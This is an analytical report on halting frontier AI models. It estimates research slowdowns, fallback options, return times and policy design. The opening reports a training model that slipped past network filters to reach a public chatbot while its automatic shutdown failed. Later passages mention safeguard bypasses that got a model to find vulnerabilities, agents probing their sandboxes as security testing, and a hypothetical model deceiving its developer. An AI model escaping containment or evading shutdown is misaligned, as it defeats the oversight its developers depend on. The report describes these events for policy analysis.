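OpenAI came closest to a full halt in September. On September 20, a model in training that was supposed to have no live internet access found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to train a new model from scratch, with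 more work on alignment, rather than resume that run.

OpenAI then extended the stop to its other most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's wording, which covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". An agent that writes and runs code uses tools, so during the pause staff could neither study these models nor use them as research assistants. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that internal use, like training, had to be resumed.

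Qianlong notes that the pause did not affect ChatGPT or the paid service for outside developers. OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. If the pause did not cover the released version, staff could fall back on a nearly new model, and the capability gap may have been small.

OpenAI probably kept using its strongest models for security testing while training was stopped. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of agents tried to break out of the restricted environments before training resumed on October 1. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* states that the company used its strongest models for these tests. A weaker model might have missed a way out that a stronger one would later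 find, so a developer may need to keep using a model to make it safe enough to use again.

The pause had no obvious lasting effect on how much staff used agents. The median researcher's daily use was four times as high in October, after the pause, as in mid-August, before it. At eleven days, the pause was also short enough for staff to postpone the tasks that most need the strongest model, which they could not do in a halt of several months.

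OpenAI could learn more from its internal records, since it already tracks each researcher's experiments and code. The most useful records would be those of staff whose projects did not involve the paused models, because they kept their research subjects and chips and lost only the help of the strongest agents. If their output was lower between September 20 and October 1 than in the weeks on either side, the size of the drop would be a direct estimate of how much a halt slows research when staff have to use a weaker tool.

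## Turning to rival vendors' models and open-weight models

A developer that has lost its strongest model can also use rival vendors' models or open-weight models. The leading vendors release models at different times, so a rival's latest model may be better than the developer's own previous model. Open-weight models are usually weaker than both, but no vendor can withdraw them.

### How the leading vendors compare

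The Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), the benchmarking company that runs it, made the tests harder in October. The table gives scores from November, with each model at its highest effort setting. The top score is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and the rest are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

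| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |

If Anthropic had to stop Fable 5.2, it would lose six points by going back to Opus 5.5 and three by buying access to GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had to stop GPT-6.2 Astra, it would lose five points by going back to its own next-best models and gain three by switching to Fable 5.2.

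That last comparison is probably too favorable. Fable 5.2 was on sale before any such halt, so if OpenAI's researchers were not already using it, they presumably had reasons that outweighed its three-point advantage. Those reasons would still apply after a halt, though the alternative to Fable 5.2 would be worse.

The ranking also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 difficult tasks from fields that include software engineering, alignment and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon has 92% of Fable 5.2's score on the Intelligence Index but only 66% of its score on these harder tasks. Artificial Analysis found no improvement on coding agents from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, so an OpenAI engineer who lost access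 to GPT-6.2 Astra might have little reason to use anything other than GPT-6 Astra.

Rankings change quickly too. Google's best score on the Intelligence Index was 50 in late October and 60 three weeks later. A developer that chose an outside fallback model in advance would have to keep reviewing that choice.

### A worked comparison

Older scores from Epoch AI allow a rough calculation of research speed, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated what a point on Epoch AI's index is worth (about 9% more research effort). Suppose OpenAI had stopped GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, in May 2026, and that GPT-5.5 had given its staff a labour uplift of 4. Greenblatt's formula then gives these results:

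| Fallback | Points lost | Labour uplift | Residual speed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (rival) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.66 | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 (predecessor) | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1.63 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 2.3 | 1.38 | 50% |

Labour uplift here is only 4% higher with the rival's model, Gemini, than with the predecessor, GPT-5.4. If unfamiliar tools or rules about confidential code made staff 5% less productive with Gemini, GPT-5.4 would have been the better choice. The order of the two is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 alone runs from 155.4 to 165.8. The open-weight model is clearly behind but keeps about half of the speedup.

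An outside model is therefore worth the trouble mainly when the developer's own next-best model is well behind the stopped one. That can happen after an unusually large jump between generations, or when an order covers several of the developer's models. A developer whose stopped model was unreleased and far ahead of the market gains less from using an outside model, because rivals sell only what they have released.

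### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

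Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, including one from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute also tests hacking ability, and Import AI (2026) reports the institute's July results.

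| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | A suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | Open-weight models generally | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
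| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a model three months behind the leading model has 56% of its time horizon, compared with 21% for a model eight months behind.

The estimates differ partly because CAISI's is for one model from the spring, while Raschka's is for the best model in December. The choice of test explains more of the difference. AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with proprietary models from August to November 2025 on narrow hacking tasks, but found a somewhat longer lag on simulated attacks that take many steps. AI research also takes many steps, so the longer estimates may be the better guide.

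The estimates don't agree on the trend either. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate fell from a range of 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a line through Intelligence Index scores and found that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin gave this projection little weight because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

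A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of the time, matched a proprietary model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 had just scored 60. A sudden jump by the leading model does not show up in the lag until later, but a researcher who loses that model immediately loses the full difference in ability.

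### Equal scores, unequal use

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported in late October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed.

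Private tests are harder to train for, but the new tests are also harder in general, so the change doesn't prove that Moonshot had tuned its model to the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the code, no open-weight model scored above 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

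The match with Fable 5.1 that Raschka found holds only on average. On a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to single-number comparisons because they hide which abilities the open models have caught up on.

Distillation could produce this pattern, since it passes on a model's skills unevenly. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and links the accusation to the weak hacking-test results of an earlier model, Kimi K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. These scores are weak evidence for distillation, since CAISI based the Kimi figure on a single benchmark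 of 41 tasks and called the comparison preliminary.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, just under five months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models are already useful for ordinary programming. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. After a halt, researchers could probably use such a model for routine coding. That assessment doesn't show how well the model would do on unpublished problems inside a leading developer's own codebase.

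### What stands in the way of buying from a rival

In 2025, the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic barred customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude that summer, accusing it of breaking these terms, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had sharply reduced access for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI was expected to buy. A developer under a halt would be asking a rival for an exception when a refusal would hurt it most, though the rival might still agree for the money.

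Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than the contract. A coding agent has to read the code it works on, and a developer's code contains its training methods. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. An OpenAI researcher who used Fable 5 under those terms would have left a month of research code on a competitor's servers. Staff could avoid using the rival's model on the most sensitive projects, but speed probably matters most on those projects.

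Customers also get the public version of a model, with its safety filters. Kan and colleagues found that filters lowered the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they list alignment research among the affected fields. Customers may also face usage limits, since the vendor needs its chips for its own research and other customers.

Price is less of a problem than it appears. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $40 per million written. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of its models a day, but OpenAI pays only for the chips. Buying the same amount from a rival at list prices would cost about $600,000 per researcher for 250 working days. That is expensive, but the models would run on the rival's chips, leaving OpenAI's own free for experiments. Choosing the best model costs more. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 cost $26.54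 and took 44 minutes per task, while Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task in October.

### What an open-weight model needs

A developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so its code stays within the company. Nobody can impose a usage limit or cut off access. The staff can also train the model further on their own code, which a vendor would rarely allow with a proprietary model.

The hardware is a serious obstacle for a university but a minor one for a leading developer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, so storing them alone requires at least ten chips with 288 gigabytes each. A developer that has just stopped its strongest model has far more chips than that free, although it would need many such groups to serve all its researchers.

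Smaller models are cheaper to run. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost per task of $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, $0.94 for Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) and $0.32 for GLM-5.2 (753 billion). The savings could pay for several attempts at each task, though repeated attempts would have the same limits as with an older proprietary model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes with its own licence, which a company's lawyers would have to review. An American developer may also hesitate to give a Chinese model access to its research systems, and the alternative, Amazon Ergo, is about three months further behind. If OpenAI or Anthropic could still use their own earlier models, either open-weight model would be a step down. Open-weight models are more useful to them as a fallback, in case an order covers those earlier models and rivals refuse to sell access to theirs.

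### The June 2026 suspension

The US government forced one such switch in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

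| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The directive arrives, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | The government allows Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the directive. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The ability that worried the government therefore remained available throughout the suspension, both in commercial models and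 in one that was free to download.

All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did OpenAI's, which the directive did not cover. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. It is unclear whether they meant Mythos 5 or an earlier model.

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that automated jobs stopped halfway and companies rushed to substitute rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Nobody has published figures on how many customers moved or how many went back to Opus 4.8. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best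 models away from people who defend computer systems. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first.

Fable 5 came back after 19 days with tighter limits. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Until July 7, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to pay for it separately.

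### Anthropic's own researchers

The directive applied to Anthropic's foreign-national employees, including those in the United States. Fortune (2026) confirmed this the next day, and *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of the staff are foreign nationals. Hengesbaugh expected the order to rest on "deemed export" rules, which treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country much like sending it abroad (*US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models*). Anthropic announced the suspension for customers and users but did not say whether its US-national employees kept using the models for research.

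The answer affects how much research slows. In the survey case, the uplift falls from 4 to 2.52. If all staff lose the model, research slows by 18%, which over 19 days means about three and a half days of lost progress. If people who keep the model do half of the research labour, the average uplift is 3.26 and research slows by 9%, which means less than two days lost.

The actual loss was probably even smaller. If Mythos Preview stayed available, researchers could go back to that April model, which was closer to the stopped model than Opus 4.6 was to Mythos Preview. An effect of a day or two would not show up in any benchmark trend, so we can't use METR's later finding that Anthropic had accelerated to judge whether the suspension slowed it.

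### What customers' switching can and cannot tell us

The customers had used Fable 5 for at most three days, so few can have rebuilt their work around it, and most could go back to working as they had the week before. A developer's researchers, by contrast, may have used a model for months and written their tools for it. The payments company Stripe, which had early access, used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. Losing the model partway through such a project would have disrupted a company much more.

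Ordinary customers can also buy from any vendor they like. A payments company that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't break a ban on building competing models, and its code is of little use to OpenAI. Anthropic's researchers would have come up against that ban, and their code would have been useful to OpenAI. How quickly customers found substitutes is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer could.

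No one measured how well the substitutes worked either. The closest evidence is METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. Customers in June had the newer Opus 4.8, so they probably lost less speed than that on similar tasks.

The observation about frozen jobs is the most useful one for a developer. An agent that has worked for hours has a plan and a record of what it has tried, and another vendor's model may not be able to continue from these. A sudden halt at OpenAI would interrupt a great many such jobs at once. Hengesbaugh advises companies to build workflows that can use several models, but concedes that this may be costly and inefficient. A developer could similarly reduce the disruption by regularly running part of its work on a fallback model.

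### The rest of the field

While Anthropic's models were off, OpenAI's researchers lost only whatever use they had made of Fable 5. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26. Semafor reports that the White House had asked OpenAI to release its next model only to approved users. The request delayed sales, but it did not stop OpenAI's staff from using the model in their research.

How soon a rival overtakes a halted developer in research depends on the developer's lead. In the survey case, the halted developer continues at 1.44 times the unaided pace and an equally productive rival at 1.76 times, so a lead of one calendar month would last about five and a half months. In models that people can use, the rival is ahead from the first day if it sells something better than the halted developer's fallback.

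A long halt could also shift researchers and computing power to rivals. Researchers who want to work with the strongest models have a reason to leave, especially if an order bars them because of their nationality. A developer that loses customers may give up rented computing power, which a rival can then rent. In Greenblatt's equation, a rival that gained 10% more research labour and 10% more experiment compute would make software progress 10% faster, and its overall speed would rise from 1.76 to 1.91. If the rival was already level with the halted developer, the world's best models would then improve faster than without the halt.

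Nineteen days was probably too short for much of this to happen in June. New staff also take time to become useful, and some would duplicate work the rival's own staff were already doing, so 10% is an upper limit. Albergotti pointed out that applying the same rule to every American developer could make frontier research unprofitable or even illegal, because so many foreigners work in it. Rivals would then have no advantage to offer those researchers, and developers outside the United States would gain instead.

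## How soon the stopped capability comes back

Stopping one model only delays its level of capability, because research continues with the fallback and eventually someone trains a model as good as the stopped one. The *return time* is how long that takes.

### The return-time formula

Researchers who start from the fallback have to close the capability gap, and they make progress at the residual speed:

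return time = capability gap ÷ (older rate of progress × residual speed)

The older rate is the pace before AI contributed much to research.

Going back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would mean losing about 8 points on Anthropic's index, which used to rise by about 15.5 points a year. In the survey case, staff with Opus 4.6 work at a residual speed of 1.44. The surveys imply a speed of 1.75 for Mythos Preview itself, so that speed applies only if staff find an equally useful fallback.

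| Residual speed | Points gained per year | Return time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI help) | 15.5 | 6.2 months |
| 1.44 | 22.3 | 4.3 months |
| 1.75 | 27.1 | 3.5 months |

These results are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different sources. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated the gap by eye from a graph, and the residual speeds combine staff surveys with an equation whose constants are guesses. If the true gap were two points larger, the middle result would rise by about a month.

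The older rate is uncertain too. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures. On three of them, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The choice of baseline period can therefore change the return time as much as the choice of fallback does.

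The answer is similar if we start from Anthropic's newer trend, which rises by 28.8 points a year, 13.3 more than the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, and the fallback keeps 58% of AI's contribution, progress after the halt continues at about 24 points a year and the gap closes in 3.9 months. If AI caused only 44% of the increase, as Tadepalli calculates, the gap closes in 3.6 months, because more of the increase comes from chips, which the developer keeps.

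### Retraining, training time and later models

The formula treats the eight points as progress that researchers have to make again. The stopped model's developer usually doesn't have to, because it still has the code, the data and the training methods. Unless the order covers those too, the developer can train a similar model as soon as it has the chips. The formula better fits a rival that starts at the fallback's level, or a developer that no longer trusts the methods behind the stopped model.

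A new model also needs a minimum amount of time for training and testing, however fast the research goes. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists training time among the possible limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If training and testing take three months, the replacement would take at least that long, even if researchers working at four times the unaided pace could close the eight-point gap in about seven weeks.

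Sometimes the replacement is already in training when the halt begins. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and released Mythos 5 on June 9. If someone had halted only Mythos Preview on April 7, Anthropic's staff would probably have had an equal or better model within about two months, or a little later if they needed Mythos Preview to help finish Mythos 5.

Research also speeds up as better replacements arrive. If the speed rose steadily from 1.44 to 1.76 as this gap closed, the capability would return in 3.9 months instead of 4.3, less than two weeks sooner.

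Later models can be delayed by less time than the stopped capability takes to return. A developer that goes without the capability for 4.3 months, and works at a speed of 1.44 instead of 1.76 during that time, falls behind by only about three and a half weeks if it keeps everything it has learned. If it has to discard the methods behind the stopped model and find others, its later models are late by the full 4.3 months.

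### What the order stops, and where

How soon the capability returns, and who brings it back, depends on whether the order also covers training and on how many developers it applies to.

| What the order stops | Who probably restores the capability | Rough return time |
|---|---|---|
| Use of one model | The same developer, or a rival with an equal model | The length of a training run, or less if a successor or a rival's equal already exists |
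| Use of the model, and training of equal models, at one developer | A rival | From no time to several months |
| Use and training at every developer the order reaches | An open-weight developer outside its reach | Three to eight months, or longer if open-weight progress slows |

A developer can recover most easily from an order that stops only the use of one model. The developer can immediately use the freed chips for a replacement, and the order doesn't prevent the replacement from having the same dangerous ability.

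If the order also bars the developer from training equal models, it can still train slightly weaker ones. It then recovers most of its research speed, but not the stopped capability. Its staff also continue to find improvements that they can't yet use in a stronger model. A year of progress at a residual speed of 1.44 amounts to about 22 index points, so the first model after the ban could be far better than the one the order stopped.

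The jump would probably be smaller than that, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run four times as efficient. A developer that can do only small runs might reject such a design or be unable to confirm that it works.

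For everyone else, the capability returns as soon as a rival matches it. Google's progress in 2026 suggests that this can happen quickly even when the rival starts well behind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the companies' best-known public models. In the spring, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was far weaker than Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but by November the three companies were roughly even. Google's internal models were presumably weaker than the other two companies' throughout, and may still be, so a rival could take longer to match a stopped model that had not been released.

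If an order covers use and training at every leading developer but does not reach some open-weight developers, the stopped capability returns when those open-weight developers catch up. Current estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading developers' models, so at their current pace they would reach the stopped level in about that time. Their progress could slow, however, because some open-weight developers may depend on distilling stronger models, and the order would leave them with none to distill. At half their current pace, they would take six to sixteen months.

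### If faster research keeps getting faster

A four-month delay can be trivial or very important, depending on how fast AI progresses afterwards. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, February 2026) argues that many disagreements about AI policy come down to this speed. People who worry little about the risks often also expect human-level AI within a few years, but they expect it to transform the world slowly.

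METR's findings at Anthropic led Cotra to write that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year if the acceleration compounds. It would compound because better models speed up researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. If researchers already do a year's work in a month, the next models would let them do it in even less time.

Suppose progress now runs at twice the unaided pace, and this pace doubles every six months. The table compares a developer that continues without interruption with one four months behind on the same path.

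| Pace over the next year | Progress without a delay | Progress with a four-month delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 24 months' worth | 16 months' worth | 8 months' worth |
| Doubles every six months | 52 months' worth | 26 months' worth | 26 months' worth |

The doubling time is invented, but it shows why people who expect compounding care so much about short delays. If every developer loses four months, governments and safety researchers get four more months before each month starts to bring more change than the last. If only one developer loses four months, its rivals may get more than two years' worth of progress ahead.

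In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also expect strong compounding. After METR's report, all of them forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a long enough halt across the field would change it.

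One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave further reasons in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thinks that research will probably accelerate a great deal once AI has fully automated it, and that current weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. He thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

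Erdil puts the chance that progress explodes through software alone at around 20%. AI would have to use a fixed supply of chips, and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, many orders of magnitude more efficiently. Erdil does not think the evidence is strong enough to expect this, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Four months is about a third of the time left on Cotra's extrapolation, but only about 2.5% on Erdil's median.

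If chips set the pace, a halt also has less lasting effect, because new chips continue to arrive during it.

### Reasons to expect bottlenecks

Human judgment is another possible bottleneck. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. The first is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold in a large training run, which researchers can check by doing the run. The second is judging whether a better score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI improves equally fast at both, the adapted model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If AI improves one-sixth as fast at the second, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029. That delay is far longer than any of the return times above, so the relative speed of improvement, which has not been measured,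 affects the date more than halting a single model would.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. He compares this with software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but release features only moderately faster. AI research has one advantage over software engineering, because a training run gives a score, while the value of a software feature depends on what customers do with it.

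Progress could also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which a model's efficiency depends on two processes and AI helps improve only one of them. If both processes use equal resources at first, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total, and the other then limits further progress. A halt during such a spurt would delay a limited gain that would not have led to an explosion.

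Tadepalli doubts that AI is speeding up researchers as much as the faster forecasts require. Tadepalli calculates that if the labour uplift were 7, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI's staff survey suggests a much smaller uplift. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team, or 30% of its compute, to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of 10% to 12%. These figures understate the benefit over having no AI, because they compare frontier AI with an older model. But a halt would also make a developer fall back on an older model, and by this estimate, going back about ten months would slow OpenAI's research by only about a tenth.

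Tadepalli also notes that METR studied only how far AI speeds up AI research. Even a fully automated research process might need data from other fields before its models could outperform experts in those fields. METR's evidence can't settle whether it would, and it doesn't clearly support rapid compounding in AI research either. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

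Staff polls offer a rough test of whether the feedback can already sustain itself. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 4 times in April and 12 times in October. At 28.8 index points a year, the models gained about 14 points in those six months, so each point raised the reported speedup by about 8%. That is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate and well below their 15% threshold for self-sustaining feedback. However, the polls are informal, and Anthropic's index differs from theirs.

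So the feedback was probably too weak in autumn 2026 for progress to keep accelerating by itself. That doesn't make Cotra's scenario unlikely for 2027, because developers are still adding people and chips, and each point may be worth much more once AI can do nearly all of the research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the dates dramatically. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

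Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's 20% still means a one-in-five chance that the next few years include a period when a four-month delay matters a great deal.

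## Whether an order should name a model, a capability level or a use

A halt order can name a single model, or it can cover every model above a stated level of ability, whatever its name or maker (a *capability-level order*). It can also forbid one use, such as research to build better models, and leave the models available for everything else. The choice determines which fallback models researchers may still use, and so how fast they can work.

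Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough comparison between an order that names a model and one that sets a capability level. In the earlier example, OpenAI's staff worked at 1.76 times the unaided pace with GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. If an order had named only GPT-5.5, they could have switched to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or their own GPT-5.4 and lost 6% or 7% of their speed. An order covering every model that scored above 156 would have stopped those two as well. With the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, the staff would have lost 22% of their speed, or somewhat less if a better model had scored just under 156.

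### Naming one model

An order that names a model needs no test or definition. The developer knows which service to turn off, and in June Anthropic had only 90 minutes to do it. Such an order binds only the people who have the model, but it stops everything they do with it, including customers' work and research into the model's faults.

An order that names a single model covers too little. A rival may sell a model that is almost as good, and the developer can train the stopped model a little further and give the result a new version number. The order could close that second gap by also covering every saved copy and every model trained from the original or on its outputs. Someone would then have to find them all, and OpenAI took six days to find the last saved version of the research model it shut down in July. Even that wording would not cover a successor trained from scratch. If new models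 arrive every four months, the government would have to write three orders a year for each developer.

An order that names a model works best when the problem is specific to that model. If a training run produces a model that deceives its developer, the previous model and a retrained replacement may not have the same fault. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it abandoned a training run and started over. But when the problem is an ability, such as hacking, the next model will probably be better at it.

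### Naming a capability level

A capability-level order covers rivals' models and later versions without naming them, but it needs a test, a threshold on that test and an authority to apply both. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government learn to measure frontier models with a single index, such as Epoch AI's. They would add some private benchmarks to make the index harder to game, and let third parties test models that companies have not yet released.

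Developers would adapt to the line by training models that score just below it. In the May example, OpenAI could have trained a model that scored just under 156, which would have brought research back to about 1.62 times the unaided pace. Better models could not have raised the pace further while the line stayed at 156, but after a named-model order, the full speed returns with the next model.

Capability scores are too noisy to justify treating models with nearly equal scores differently. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored half a point above GPT-5.4, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5 was about ten points wide. A limit set between Gemini and GPT-5.4 would have stopped the first and allowed the second for no good reason. A regulator can add a safety margin by setting the legal limit below the level that would actually be dangerous. The top of GPT-5.5's interval was 7.6 points above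 its estimate. At Anthropic's recent pace of 28.8 points a year, measured on its own similar index, a 7.6-point margin equals about three months of progress. The lower limit would still separate close cases arbitrarily, but it would stop more dangerous models, along with more harmless ones.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, known as the harness. A better harness can raise the score sharply, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so an older model that was legal in March could exceed the limit in June without being retrained. Testers can reduce this problem by using the best tools they can find and repeating the test every few months. A company that had built a product on the older model would need some notice before losing access to it.

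A capability limit low enough to slow research much would also hurt people who do no AI research. In May, a limit of 156 would have taken models from OpenAI's and Google's ordinary customers to restrain a handful of research teams. It would also have stopped some safety work. OpenAI, for example, relied on its strongest models to look for ways out of its training environment before resuming training in October.

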